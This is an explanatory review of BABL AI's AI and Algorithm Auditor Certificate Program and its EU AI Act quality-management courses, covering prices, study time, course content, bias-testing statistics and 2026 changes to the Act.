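# BABL AI's AI and Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program and training courses

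## What BABL AI offers, to whom and at what price

BABL AI is a company that audits AI systems and teaches others to do so. Shea Brown, an astrophysicist who taught at the University of Iowa, founded it in 2018. A case study on the UK government's website, *BABL AI*, describes one of its services, independent audits of software that scores candidates for hiring or promotion. The company developed them for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of such software and publication of the results.

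BABL AI sells its courses online through the Algorithmic Bias Lab, its research and education division. Students will see the lab's name on the store and BABL AI's on the main website. The main product is the AI and Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program (the "auditor program" from here on), which has five courses, a capstone project (a final practical assignment on one AI system) and an exam. Smaller programs cover the EU AI Act, AI governance and AI testing. Almost everything known about the training comes from BABL AI itself, and the company has published conflicting figures on some basic matters, such as how long a course takes.

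### Audit, assurance and assessment

People who work on AI ethics often use "audit" for any close look at an algorithm. Carrier and Brown (2021) objected to this in *Taxonomy*, a report for the standards non-profit ForHumanity, because the word already has a settled meaning in financial auditing, where it implies independence and legal liability.

In an assessment, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might hire a consultant to look for ways the software could disadvantage women and to suggest fixes. The consultant works for the company, and nobody outside it needs to see the report.

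Suppose instead that the company publicly claims its software selects men and women at rates within a stated tolerance of each other. Assurance is an independent opinion, based on evidence, that people can rely on such a claim. The practitioner acts on behalf of third parties, here the employers and applicants who will depend on the opinion, and can be liable to them if it is wrong. An algorithm audit examines the system and its governance against stated criteria, which here would include the tolerance and the method of measuring it.

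Carrier and Brown distinguished audit from assurance more strictly than this. They held that an audit needs third-party rules, usually legally binding, that give a clear yes or no, while assurance can also use softer guidelines. They concluded that most services examining AI at the time were assessments or consulting at best, regardless of what sellers called them. The glossary in BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) uses a looser definition of assessment, as a broad evaluation that often includes audit and assurance, whereas the 2021 report treated assessment as separate from both.

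In practice, the wording of the claim matters most. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that an auditor cannot audit the statement that a system is fair, but can check selection rates against a defined tolerance. His own audit opinions have this form. For example, *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (Brown, 2024) describes an audit of assertions that HackerRank, a hiring-software company, had made about its bias testing, and of the documents behind them.

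BABL AI accepts in its handbook that financial auditors' standards are critically important for independence and professional conduct. But it argues that the technology changes quickly, that knowledge of its effects on society changes too, and that an auditor needs to understand both to deal with the risks when evaluating a system.

Brown offers some evidence for this from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. He writes that the Big Four accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but had trouble assessing how the algorithms actually behaved. An organization with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, which an audit of the documents will not catch. He adds that firms with the technical skill often lack deep training in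 assurance, and vice versa.

This is a reasonable case for teaching auditors some machine learning, though it comes from someone who sells the teaching. It supports the courses less than it first seems to, because Brown blames the trouble under the Digital Services Act mostly on the lack of an accepted standard for how a platform's algorithms should behave. Training can help an auditor write criteria for a single engagement, but it cannot create a recognized standard.

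### How the catalogue grew

BABL AI announced the auditor program, with early pricing, at the end of March 2023 in the notes to its podcast episode *AI Governance Report & Auditor Training*. Three weeks later, in the notes to another episode of the same podcast, *Lunchtime BABLing with Dr. Shea Brown*, it gave the starting date as 8 May 2023. That is the best available date for the first cohort, a group that one student's testimonial also mentions.

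The first two students finished within about five months. Werner (2023) announced their graduation on 10 October in *BABL AI Celebrates First Graduates from AI Auditing Certification Program*, which listed the five core courses and a short sixth course on finding work in AI ethics consulting. On 4 November, Brown (2023) devoted most of a podcast episode, *AI and Algorithm Auditing Certificate*, to the program and offered listeners 20% off every course.

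On 9 December 2024, Werner (2024) announced the full certification in *BABL AI Launches AI & Algorithm Auditor Certification Program with Credly Badge*, along with a digital badge that graduates can display online. According to Werner, BABL AI first built the program to train its own auditors, and feedback from "hundreds of professionals and students" shaped the public version. The company already called the program a certification in 2023. The difference in 2024 seems to be that students had to pass a capstone and an exam, neither of which appears in the 2023 announcement.

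The range then expanded beyond courses for auditors. In February 2026, Recker and Brown introduced a five-week bootcamp on testing AI systems in *Lunchtime BABLing with Dr. Shea Brown*, with room for about 30 people. By June 2026, the Algorithmic Bias Lab had 25 products in its store: 19 courses, five bundles and a subscription. Three of the courses are capstone-and-exam units, and the other 16 are teaching courses, including one in German.

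BABL AI sorts its training into three tiers. Short introductory courses serve employees who use AI at work and need to know its risks. Specialist courses last one to two weeks and teach professionals a single subject, such as bias testing or impact assessment. The certification programs bundle several courses with a capstone and an exam. The tiers differ more clearly in price than in length, since students can finish the introductory course *Understanding Algorithmic Bias* in about a week, which is about as long as the shortest specialist courses.

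### Students and prerequisites

Despite its name, the auditor program is not mainly for people who already work as auditors. In BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program*, the main web page for the program, the company addresses governance, risk and compliance staff who have to carry out risk or impact assessments. Their employers use or develop high-risk AI systems, the category in the EU AI Act that carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. BABL AI also recommends the program to three other groups:

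- consultants in AI ethics and governance
- procurement specialists who worry about the risks that AI vendors bring in
- employees of venture capital firms who want to include AI risks in their checks before investing

Only one of the five courses deals specifically with auditing, and BABL AI presents the rest as teaching transferable skills for companies, governments and civil society groups. Consistent with this, the graduates it quotes include an AI governance expert at ING Bank, a manager at the retailer Target and a technology lawyer. Because the company chose the quotations, they give some idea of who enrolls but very little of how the typical student fares.

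Anyone can take a course, and a student who scores at least 70% receives a certificate of completion for that course. The company recommends knowing algebra, basic calculus and introductory statistics, and considers some coding ability helpful but optional.

BABL AI has published two different entry rules for the certification. In its store in January 2026, it required an undergraduate degree or equivalent coursework, which it could waive, and the mathematics. On its main program page in July 2026, it only recommended the mathematics and didn't mention a degree. The 2024 handbook doesn't require a degree either. Perhaps the company dropped the degree rule or never updated one of the pages. Someone without a degree should ask before paying for the whole program, although the waiver suggests the rule was never very strict.

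### Prices

BABL AI sells the same material in several ways, and the price depends heavily on which one a student picks. These are the latest dated prices:

| Product | Contents | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | One beginner's subject | $99 (September 2026) |
| Core course of the auditor program | One of the five core subjects | $599 (July 2025) |
| AI Governance for Business Professionals | Three courses, capstone, exam | $899 (September 2026) |
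| AI Governance for Legal Professionals | Four courses, capstone, exam | $1,199 (September 2026) |
| Auditor program | Five courses, capstone, exam | $2,999 (July 2025) |
| Subscription | All courses | $199 a month or $1,999 a year (April 2026) |

The $2,999 price for the auditor program is the least certain in the table. It may be out of date, because BABL AI's September 2026 catalogue lists prices for the business and legal programs but not for this one. The $599 price comes from an Algorithmic Bias Lab listing for the machine-learning course. If the other four core courses cost the same, buying all five separately would cost $2,995, which is $4 less than the program.

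That is odd, because BABL AI advertises a 20% discount on the full package, or 15% through a payment plan. There are probably two packages, one that includes the capstone and exam and another with the five courses and the short consulting course. The 20% discount would then apply to the second package. At $599 per course, that package would cost about $2,396, or about $2,546 through the payment plan. These figures are calculated from the advertised percentages, and the checkout price could differ.

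BABL AI offers further discounts to university students and staff, non-profit employees, military personnel, and members of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a professional body that Brown helped to found. It does not publish the size of these discounts, so anyone eligible has to ask.

Subscribing monthly can cost much less than buying the bundle. BABL AI estimates two weeks for each of the five courses, so all five would take ten weeks and three monthly payments, or $597. The capstone takes extra time and, according to the handbook, BABL AI holds the exam only about once a month, so a fourth payment is likely. That brings the total to $796, a little over a quarter of the bundle's price. The yearly plan makes sense only for someone who expects to subscribe for at least eleven months.

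All of this assumes that the subscription covers the capstone and the exam, which it probably does. On the page for *Algorithms, AI & Machine Learning*, BABL AI describes the subscription as unlimited access to all courses, "including multiple industry-recognized certification programs". The Algorithmic Bias Lab has also listed the auditor capstone and exit exam as free. But BABL AI explicitly names the auditor certification only for a different product, a bundle that gives customers lifetime access to everything. The number of courses doesn't confirm what the subscription covers either. The subscription offered 17 in April 2026, while the store had 19 in June, or 16 without the capstone units. A student who plans to take this route should first get BABL AI to confirm the coverage in writing.

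If it does confirm this, a student who pays out of pocket has little reason to buy the bundle. The same $2,999 would pay for fifteen months of subscription, far longer than even a slow student is likely to need.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a rival credential. It charges non-members $1,195 for its *AI Governance Professional (AIGP) Online Training* and $799 for the *AIGP Exam*, a total of $1,994. BABL AI's auditor program costs about 50% more than that when bought as a bundle, and well under half as much by subscription. The prices are not directly comparable, because BABL AI's courses should take far longer. The IAPP training carries 13 continuing-education credits, which normally means about 13 hours.

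### Study time and refunds

It is hard to say how much longer. BABL AI estimates about 30 hours of work per course, spread over roughly two weeks, in its store, and one week of dedicated time per course in its handbook. The two estimates are roughly consistent, since 30 hours is close to a full working week, and they imply about 150 hours for all five courses.

BABL AI's estimate for the machine-learning course is far higher, at 10 to 15 hours a week for about 12 weeks, or 120 to 180 hours in total. The course has more material than most, with 30 lectures, 26 short quizzes and four Python coding projects. But the midpoint of that range is 150 hours, the same as the figure for the whole program, so the company may have meant the estimate to cover all of it. If the estimate does apply only to the one course, the five courses would take about 20 weeks, and a subscriber would make five payments,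 totaling $995, before the capstone. The subscription would still be the much cheaper route.

BABL AI's *Algorithm Auditing & Assurance*, the one course specifically about auditing, is at the other extreme. Its two-week plan lists seven lectures, totaling about 65 minutes, and one quiz. A student who spends 30 hours on it must spend nearly all of them reading. The program is self-paced, and BABL AI reports that some students finish much faster or much more slowly than it estimates.

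Besides providing videos, BABL AI adds students to a group on the messaging service Slack, where they can ask staff questions and join live sessions with Brown. The company advertises these sessions as weekly, but one graduate it quotes remembers them as "bi-weekly".

The refund period is either 14 or 30 days. BABL AI gave 14 days for the auditor program in January 2026 and again in July. In December 2025, it gave 30 days for the lifetime bundle and invited students who had missed the deadline to ask for a refund anyway. It cited the terms of Teachable, the platform that hosts its store, for both figures, so Teachable's terms on the day of purchase should determine the period. Until a buyer has checked them, 14 days is the safer assumption. BABL AI expects a single course to take about that long.

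## What the auditor program teaches

The auditor program prepares people for junior positions. In its October 2024 handbook, BABL AI expects graduates to review audit documents under a more experienced auditor and to learn the rest on the job. It also warns that the courses don't cover everything an auditor needs to work unsupervised. The fair standard for the five core courses is therefore whether they prepare someone for supervised junior work, although some of the advertising promises more.

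BABL AI suggests starting with risk assessment and ending with auditing. Its handbook includes a sample exam case that is useful for following all five courses. The case involves software that ranks job applicants by how similar their résumés are to the job description.

### Risk and impact assessments

After this course, a student should be able to describe an AI system in its setting, work out whom it could harm and decide what to measure. The description takes the form of a CIDA narrative. The letters stand for context, input, decision and action, according to Hive Mind's *The Responsible AI Roadmap for CSOs*, a guide for civil society organizations. A short narrative for the résumé tool might read:

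- Context: a large employer receives more applications than its recruiters can read.
- Input: the tool takes in the text of each résumé and of the job description.
- Decision: it gives each résumé a similarity score and ranks the applicants.
- Action: a recruiter reads from the top of the list and stops after finding enough people to interview.

The action is easy to overlook because it happens outside the software. A bad ranking does an applicant little harm if recruiters read every résumé anyway, but someone can lose the job because of it if they stop at number 50. BABL AI's handbook links to two papers behind the method. One of them, *The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021), likewise argues that the way a loan officer uses a risk score may matter more than any statistical bias in the score.

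The student then lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone whose rights or interests the system could affect. "Applicants" is too broad a group, because the system could rank a woman returning from a career break and a man writing in his second language too low for different reasons.

The other linked paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (2022), describes how Hasan, Brown and colleagues look for harms. They read academic research and press reports, then interview users, developers and support staff. At this stage they list every plausible harm without judging its importance, so that they don't discard a serious one too early.

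They prioritize the harms only afterwards. They estimate how bad each harm would be and how likely it is, and multiply the two. They make the same estimate for the closest alternative without AI, which for the résumé tool would be recruiters reading every résumé themselves. For example, a self-driving car might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers, which would make the overall risk less pressing. But if the remaining accidents disproportionately harm people of color, Hasan and colleagues would still treat that harm as significant.

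The last step is choosing metrics. Here a metric can be any ethically important feature of the system that someone can evaluate, with or without a number. Brown and colleagues list 13 metrics in five groups: bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. They then build a relevancy matrix, a table showing how much each metric matters to each stakeholder interest.

One example is software that grades student essays. For a student's privacy, bias is rated as having low relevance and openness about data use as having high relevance. For the student's interest in avoiding discrimination, bias is rated high and openness about data use medium. The assessor looks for metrics that are highly relevant to somebody and on which the system does badly.

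The lectures in BABL AI's *Algorithmic Risk & Impact Assessments* follow the papers closely and end with mitigation and residual risk, the risk that remains after a company makes its fixes. Two recorded exercises, which take up about three of the nearly six hours of video, show students the method in use.

According to BABL AI's *Algorithm Auditing Framework* (2021), Brown, Davidovic and Hasan devised the method after they faced their first algorithm audit three years earlier and found no framework they could apply directly. The 2022 paper draws on four years of client work, but its examples are invented because of client confidentiality. Neither paper compares the method with another or measures how many harms it catches. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that scoring the metrics requires standardized rubrics and much more work, so until those rubrics exist, two careful people could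 score the same system differently.

The 2021 paper's title is also slightly misleading for a student of this program, because the work it describes is an assessment under Carrier and Brown's definitions, which Hasan and colleagues adopted a year later. An auditor needs the method mainly to judge whether a company's own risk assessment is any good.

### Governance and risk management

This course is about the organization around the AI system. A student should be able to recognize how a company uses people, activities and assets to control its AI risks, and to name the main laws and risk frameworks. BABL AI focuses on general principles because the rules change quickly.

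Suppose the employer's policy requires staff to repeat the bias test before changing how many applicants the résumé tool advances. An auditor would look for a person with the authority to block a change, evidence that staff repeat the test, and a dated record of the results. If any of these is missing, the employer may not be enforcing the policy.

The frameworks include ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on the models banks use. Another, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The laws include the EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act and New York City's hiring law.

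BABL AI's *AI Governance and Risk Management* is a survey course that lists one 15-minute lecture on regulation and one 18-minute lecture on risk frameworks. That is enough to help an auditor find the right law, but not to interpret it. The US federal material is worth checking because the handbook predates the change of administration in January 2025.

### Algorithms, AI and machine learning

BABL AI wrote this course for consultants and for risk and policy staff without a technical background. They should learn how the main kinds of machine learning differ, how a model differs from the algorithm that trained it, and why developers keep training data separate from test data. The handbook requires students only to recognize basic Python code, but BABL AI promises on its course page that they will be able to write basic algorithms. TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company that resells the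 course, states in its listing, *Algorithms, AI & Machine Learning*, that students will not learn to build AI models.

The résumé case tests this material. The tool uses an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool then calculates the cosine similarity between the vector of the job description, *a*, and that of a résumé, *b*:

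cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the job description is (3, 4) and a résumé is (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the score is 0.96. A résumé at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60, and ranks lower. The score can range from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it.

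The handbook has no answer key. One question asks whether the ranking uses supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning, and the best answer is unsupervised, because nobody gives the tool labeled examples of good and bad applicants. Human judgment still affects the ranking, because the developers tried several embedding models and kept the one whose rankings matched those of their experts. If the experts underrate applicants from less famous universities, the developers may well have picked a model that ranks them too low.

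In a harder question, the student must name a group at risk, the feature that causes the risk and the exact mechanism. For example, embedding models can learn gender stereotypes from their training text. A résumé that mentions a women's engineering society might therefore end up further from an engineering job description than an otherwise identical one, and the applicant would rank lower.

Another question reveals a problem with the basic idea of the tool. Ranking résumés by their similarity to the job description assumes that the closest match is the best candidate. An applicant who copies phrases from the advertisement could rank above a better one who doesn't.

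### Bias, accuracy and the statistics of testing

The testing course should enable non-technical auditors to talk to specialists and question their tests. Students learn basic statistics, common performance metrics, and robustness testing, which checks how a system performs on unusual or hostile inputs. They also learn to ask whether a test supports the conclusion a company draws from it. In the résumé case, experts reviewed the rankings and found them sensible, which is some evidence that the tool imitates the experts, but not that it finds people who do the job well.

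BABL AI's most useful idea here is "parameter-space thinking". The auditor lists how inputs can vary, marks the range the system will receive in use, and checks which parts of that range the tests cover.

For the résumé tool, the auditor might consider two genders, five age bands, four occupations, whether the applicant has a career gap and whether English is their first language. That makes 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 160 combinations. A vendor that tests 1,000 résumés averages about six per combination, and probably has none for some. Testing every combination properly is impossible, so the auditor needs the risk assessment to decide which gaps in the testing matter most.

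Hasan and colleagues say test data should resemble the data the system will process in use, include self-reported labels for traits such as race and gender, and contain enough cases in the ethically important regions. They prefer real résumés, but accept artificial ones designed to test for specific failures when a vendor can't get enough real ones. They also finalize the dataset before testing starts, because adding or removing a few cases can change the result of a small test.

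In the sample case, the company reports that the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women. The disparate impact ratio for women is therefore 30/40 = 0.75. Under the long-standing US four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, so this result warrants further investigation.

But the company ran its test before anyone used the tool, when it had only rankings. A ranking has no selection rate until someone decides how many of the ranked candidates to select, so the company had to assume a cutoff and assume that everyone above it would be selected.

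The choice of cutoff can change the result substantially. If the top 70 places in a ranking of 100 men and 100 women go to 40 men and 30 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, as in the handbook's case, and the ratio is 0.75. If 14 men and 6 women hold the top 20 places in the same ranking, an employer that interviews only those 20 people gets a ratio of 6/14, or 0.43. Brown and colleagues therefore want auditors to find out how a company chose and justified its cutoff, and to test how small changes affect different groups.

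The sample questions stop at the ratio, but an auditor should also ask how many people the company tested. The usual check for a difference between two rates is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the overall selection rate, which is 0.35 if the groups are the same size. By convention, a z above 1.96 is statistically significant, meaning a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the tool treated the groups alike.

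| Applicants per group | Ratio | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.5 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 4.7 | Yes |

Chance could easily explain the gap with 100 men and 100 women, but almost certainly not with 1,000 of each. The gap becomes statistically significant at about 175 per group.

A small test therefore can't rule out bias in the tool. An auditor who sees a ratio of 0.75 from 100 applicants per group should ask for more data. In a very large test, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people per group, rates of 40% and 39% differ significantly (z is about 4.6), although the ratio is 0.975 and few people would call that discrimination. The auditor needs both the ratio and the significance test.

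### Auditing and assurance

By this point a student should be able to see what might be wrong with the résumé tool. The auditing course teaches how to reach a conclusion that others can rely on. BABL AI bases the course largely on ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information.

A vendor might claim that its tool has a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women. In an attestation engagement, the vendor measures the ratio and the auditor examines the claim. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the ratio against the criteria and reports the result.

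Either way, the auditor needs suitable criteria, which have five qualities. A criterion for the ratio is relevant if it bears on discrimination, and complete if it includes everything important, such as the cutoff. It is reliable if different auditors would get consistent results from it. It is neutral if nobody has biased it toward a pass, for example by choosing the cutoff after seeing the results. It must also be understandable to the people who use the audit report. The scoring method in the 2021 paper would be hard to apply reliably until someone writes the missing rubrics.

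The auditor then plans the work around the risk of material misstatement, which is the risk that the claim contains an error or omission big enough to affect someone's decision. If the vendor reports 0.82 and the true ratio is 0.75, employers might buy a tool they would otherwise have rejected, so the error is material. Reporting 0.91 when the true ratio is 0.90 probably isn't material. BABL AI teaches that the risk depends partly on how complex the system is and how good the company's internal controls are.

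Students learn seven ways of gathering evidence:

| Procedure | Example for the résumé tool |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the test report and a sample of the data |
| Observation | Watch an engineer run the bias test |
| Confirmation | Ask an employer directly which cutoff it uses |
| Recalculation | Check that 30% divided by 40% is 0.75 |
| Reperformance | Run the bias test again independently |
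| Analytical procedures | Compare this year's ratio with last year's |
| Inquiry | Ask staff how they chose the test data |

An auditor needs enough evidence, and it has to be relevant and reliable. A thousand test results from an old version of the tool would be plentiful but could be of little relevance to the current one.

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the type of opinion. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, though not a guarantee, and the auditor states directly that the claim holds. Limited assurance requires less work, mostly inquiry and analytical procedures. The auditor concludes only that nothing suggested the claim is wrong, which gives readers less reason to trust it.

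BABL AI uses these methods in its own audits. For the HackerRank opinion, Brown lists inspecting documents and samples of test data, interviewing employees, observing parts of the company's testing and questioning the people responsible for it. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include rerunning the tests. An auditor who works this way depends heavily on recognizing a bad test from its paperwork, so the testing course matters more than its place in the program suggests.

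The standard does not include detailed procedures for examining an algorithm. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), there is no consensus on how to perform these audits, so auditors have to work out their own procedures and the quality may vary. BABL AI acknowledges this and presents the course as an account of its own practice, which is based on the established standard.

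### How deep the courses go

The courses are introductory, and resellers' descriptions sometimes overstate what they teach. TÜV Rheinland promises in *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certification Program* that students will learn to test AI models for accuracy and bias, but it says in *Bias, Accuracy & the Statistics of AI Testing* that they will learn to evaluate tests, not conduct them. The second description is more believable because it matches the handbook. The lecture times in BABL AI's *Bias, Accuracy, and the Statistics of AI Testing* also support it, with 28 minutes for statistics, probability and sampling combined.

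That should be enough for a lawyer or compliance officer to ask how many people a company tested and why it chose a particular cutoff. Someone who has taken a university statistics course will probably find little new in it. It would prepare few students to design a bias test for small, overlapping groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority.

The auditing course goes into even less depth. TÜV Rheinland's *Algorithm Auditing & Assurance* estimates that the course takes four hours and says students will learn to issue assurance opinions. BABL AI spends less than six minutes of lectures on planning and risk assessment. In the handbook, it asks students only to recognize the difference between the two types of opinion, which is much more realistic. A financial auditor will already know most of this material and will gain more from the machine-learning and testing courses.

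The program covers language models. Its machine-learning course includes prompts, fine-tuning and embeddings, and the handbook's glossary explains transformers and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. But the technical material is from 2024 and looks dated. The glossary's examples of metrics for language models include BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its overlap with a reference text and are of little use for judging whether a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice.

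Coverage of agents, AI systems that take actions by themselves, looks weaker. The glossary's "Chaining & Agents" entry explains how to connect several models in sequence but doesn't define an agent. The machine-learning course has a 17-minute lecture called "Intelligent Agents", but it may cover the older textbook concept, since it comes in the conceptual overview before the classic algorithms. No lecture title in the testing course mentions language models or agents, though the course's half-hour of examples could include them.

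The auditor program alone is unlikely to teach students how to test an agent. BABL AI has put its newer technical material in a separate bootcamp. *BABL AI Announces New AI Test, Evaluation & Red Teaming Specialist Bootcamp* (Werner, 2026) describes case studies on generative and agentic systems for people who already know some Python and statistics. The bootcamp also starts from the CIDA framework, so what students learn in the auditor program about describing a system and its risks should still be useful there.

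## Courses on the EU AI Act, AI governance and AI testing

The auditor program only touches on the EU AI Act. BABL AI teaches the Act in more detail in a separate certification for people who manage compliance inside a company.

### What the Act asks of providers

The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells or uses it under its own name. A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

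A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety check. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education and law enforcement. The résumé tool from the auditor program's sample case is high-risk because it is used in hiring.

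The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling the system in the EU, it must show through a conformity assessment that it meets them. The résumé tool's vendor can do this assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require assessment by an outside body.

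The provider also needs a quality management system (QMS), the documented policies and procedures that keep its AI systems compliant. The vendor's QMS might specify who can approve a new embedding model, which bias tests staff must repeat before approval, and how the company collects complaints from employers after a sale.

### The QMS certification

*EU AI Act* (Brown, 2024) announced the certification on 3 March 2024, four months before the EU published the final Act, at a standard price of $1,920. Three of its four courses (risk assessment, governance and testing) also belong to the auditor program. The fourth, on conformity with the Act, replaces the auditor program's machine-learning and auditing courses. Someone who has finished the auditor program needs only this course to complete all four.

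BABL AI's *EU AI Act QMS Oversight Certification Handbook* (2024) describes a supervised junior role like the one for auditors, but for evaluating quality management documents. It also states that quality managers can "provide assurance to stakeholders". This uses "assurance" loosely, because a quality manager employed by the résumé tool's vendor isn't independent of that vendor.

Students who finish all four courses receive a Professional Certificate in AI Quality Management. The higher title, Certified AI Quality Manager, also requires an exam and a code of ethics. BABL AI says the exam is mainly for qualifying its own staff, and that other students can take it only "under some circumstances". The company's sales page, *EU AI Act*, doesn't mention this restriction, so anyone who wants the title should ask about eligibility before paying.

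### The conformity course

BABL AI's course *EU AI Act Conformity Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems* has a little over three hours of video. Its lecture list starts with an overview of the Act, its risk categories and the definitions of provider and deployer, followed by about ten minutes on the duties of each. For the résumé tool, the employer's duties as a deployer would include following the vendor's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the rankings.

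The rest of the course explains how to comply. The longest lecture, at 26 minutes, covers the quality management system, and a 25-minute lecture covers risk management. Shorter lectures cover transparency, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity, and human oversight.

BABL AI expects students to be able to judge whether a provider's transparency statement complies with the Act. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool tells employers that it is "highly accurate and free from bias". A student should reject this statement because a recruiter couldn't learn from it what the score means, which applicants the tool was tested on or where it works badly. In a useful statement, the provider might warn that it tested the tool only on English résumés and that small differences in score mean little.

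Students must complete two exercises. In one, they sort AI systems into the Act's risk categories. The other is a compliance assessment, which comes after the lecture on transparency but before those on data governance and human oversight, so it probably doesn't test those later subjects much.

The course description also lists conformity assessment, including the role of outside assessors, although no lecture title mentions it. BABL AI may cover the topic under the provider's duties or the QMS, but it should be easier to find in a course named after conformity.

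### Checking the sample questions

The handbook has eight sample exam questions. Two are about the résumé tool's selection rates, one is about the NIST framework, and the other five are about how the Act classifies high-risk systems. None covers what a QMS must contain, which is odd for a certification in overseeing one. The real exam has about 40 questions, so it may cover that.

One question is what makes a system high-risk. The expected answer is that the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and must undergo third-party assessment. The other options are that the system entertains users, is open-source or handles administrative tasks, so a student could find the answer by elimination.

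The answer is correct for products but leaves out Annex III. A student who learned only this rule would wrongly conclude that the résumé tool in the same handbook isn't high-risk. BABL AI gives both routes in the handbook's glossary, so the question is incomplete but doesn't seem to reflect a misunderstanding of the Act.

A second question asks which of four systems would not be high-risk. The expected answer is a system that performs specific, limited tasks and doesn't influence human judgment, which matches an exception for Annex III systems. But another option, a system that profiles individuals, could also be correct, because profiling makes a system high-risk only if its use is already listed in Annex III. For example, a music app that profiles listeners to recommend songs isn't high-risk. The question works only if the student assumes that all the systems, apart from the safety component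 in the last option, are listed in Annex III.

BABL AI does better with a question about providers who believe their Annex III system isn't high-risk. These providers must document their assessment, register, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. This is still the rule, although the EU simplified registration in 2026.

These questions test whether someone has read a summary of the Act. Classifying a real AI system is harder, and the European Commission is supposed to publish guidelines with examples. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, those guidelines were still a draft in July 2026.

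### Changes to the Act since 2024

The handbook dates from September 2024, and the law has changed since then. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, largely because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
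| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Same date, weaker duty since July 2026 |

The résumé tool's vendor now has until December 2027 to comply with the high-risk duties. If it sells the tool before then, they will apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

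The amendments also narrowed the product route, so AI used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. They eased the QMS requirements for smaller companies too. The effort must be proportionate to the provider's size, and all small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified version previously reserved for the smallest.

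BABL AI's handbook gives no dates for the high-risk duties, so their delay didn't make it wrong. The glossary's list of banned practices is a bigger problem because it names only five, while the Act started with eight and now has ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments. The missing bans include one on AI that infers people's emotions at work, which a quality manager at a hiring-software company would need to know about.

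### The new QMS standard

EN 18286, the first European standard written to support the Act, matters even more for this certification. It sets out what a provider's QMS should contain. The European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

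The October date is the important one because, from then on, authorities presume that a provider complies with a duty if it follows the harmonised standard for that duty. BSI, the UK's national standards body, advertised this benefit in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) in July, nearly three months before it took effect.

The presumption covers only the QMS, so the résumé tool's vendor could have excellent procedures and still sell a tool that breaks the rules on data or accuracy. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the standard "changes everything". The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

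BABL AI's 2024 material relies on ISO 42001 rather than EN 18286. BSI explains that ISO 42001 isn't specific to the quality management system that the Act requires. The two standards overlap, so knowing ISO 42001 helps a student learn EN 18286, which a new quality manager will probably work with from the first week. But following ISO 42001 doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of conformity with the Act.

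BABL AI may have updated its lectures, but it hasn't advertised any update. In August 2026, its sales pages for the conformity course and the full certification mentioned neither EN 18286 nor the new dates, though both had appeared only weeks earlier. The basic material on risk categories, providers and deployers is still useful. A buyer should ask BABL AI whether the lectures are current on the standard and the deadlines, and otherwise expect to learn them elsewhere.

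### AI literacy and the introductory course

Article 4 of the Act imposes an AI literacy duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems, including low-risk ones. They originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the European Union states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

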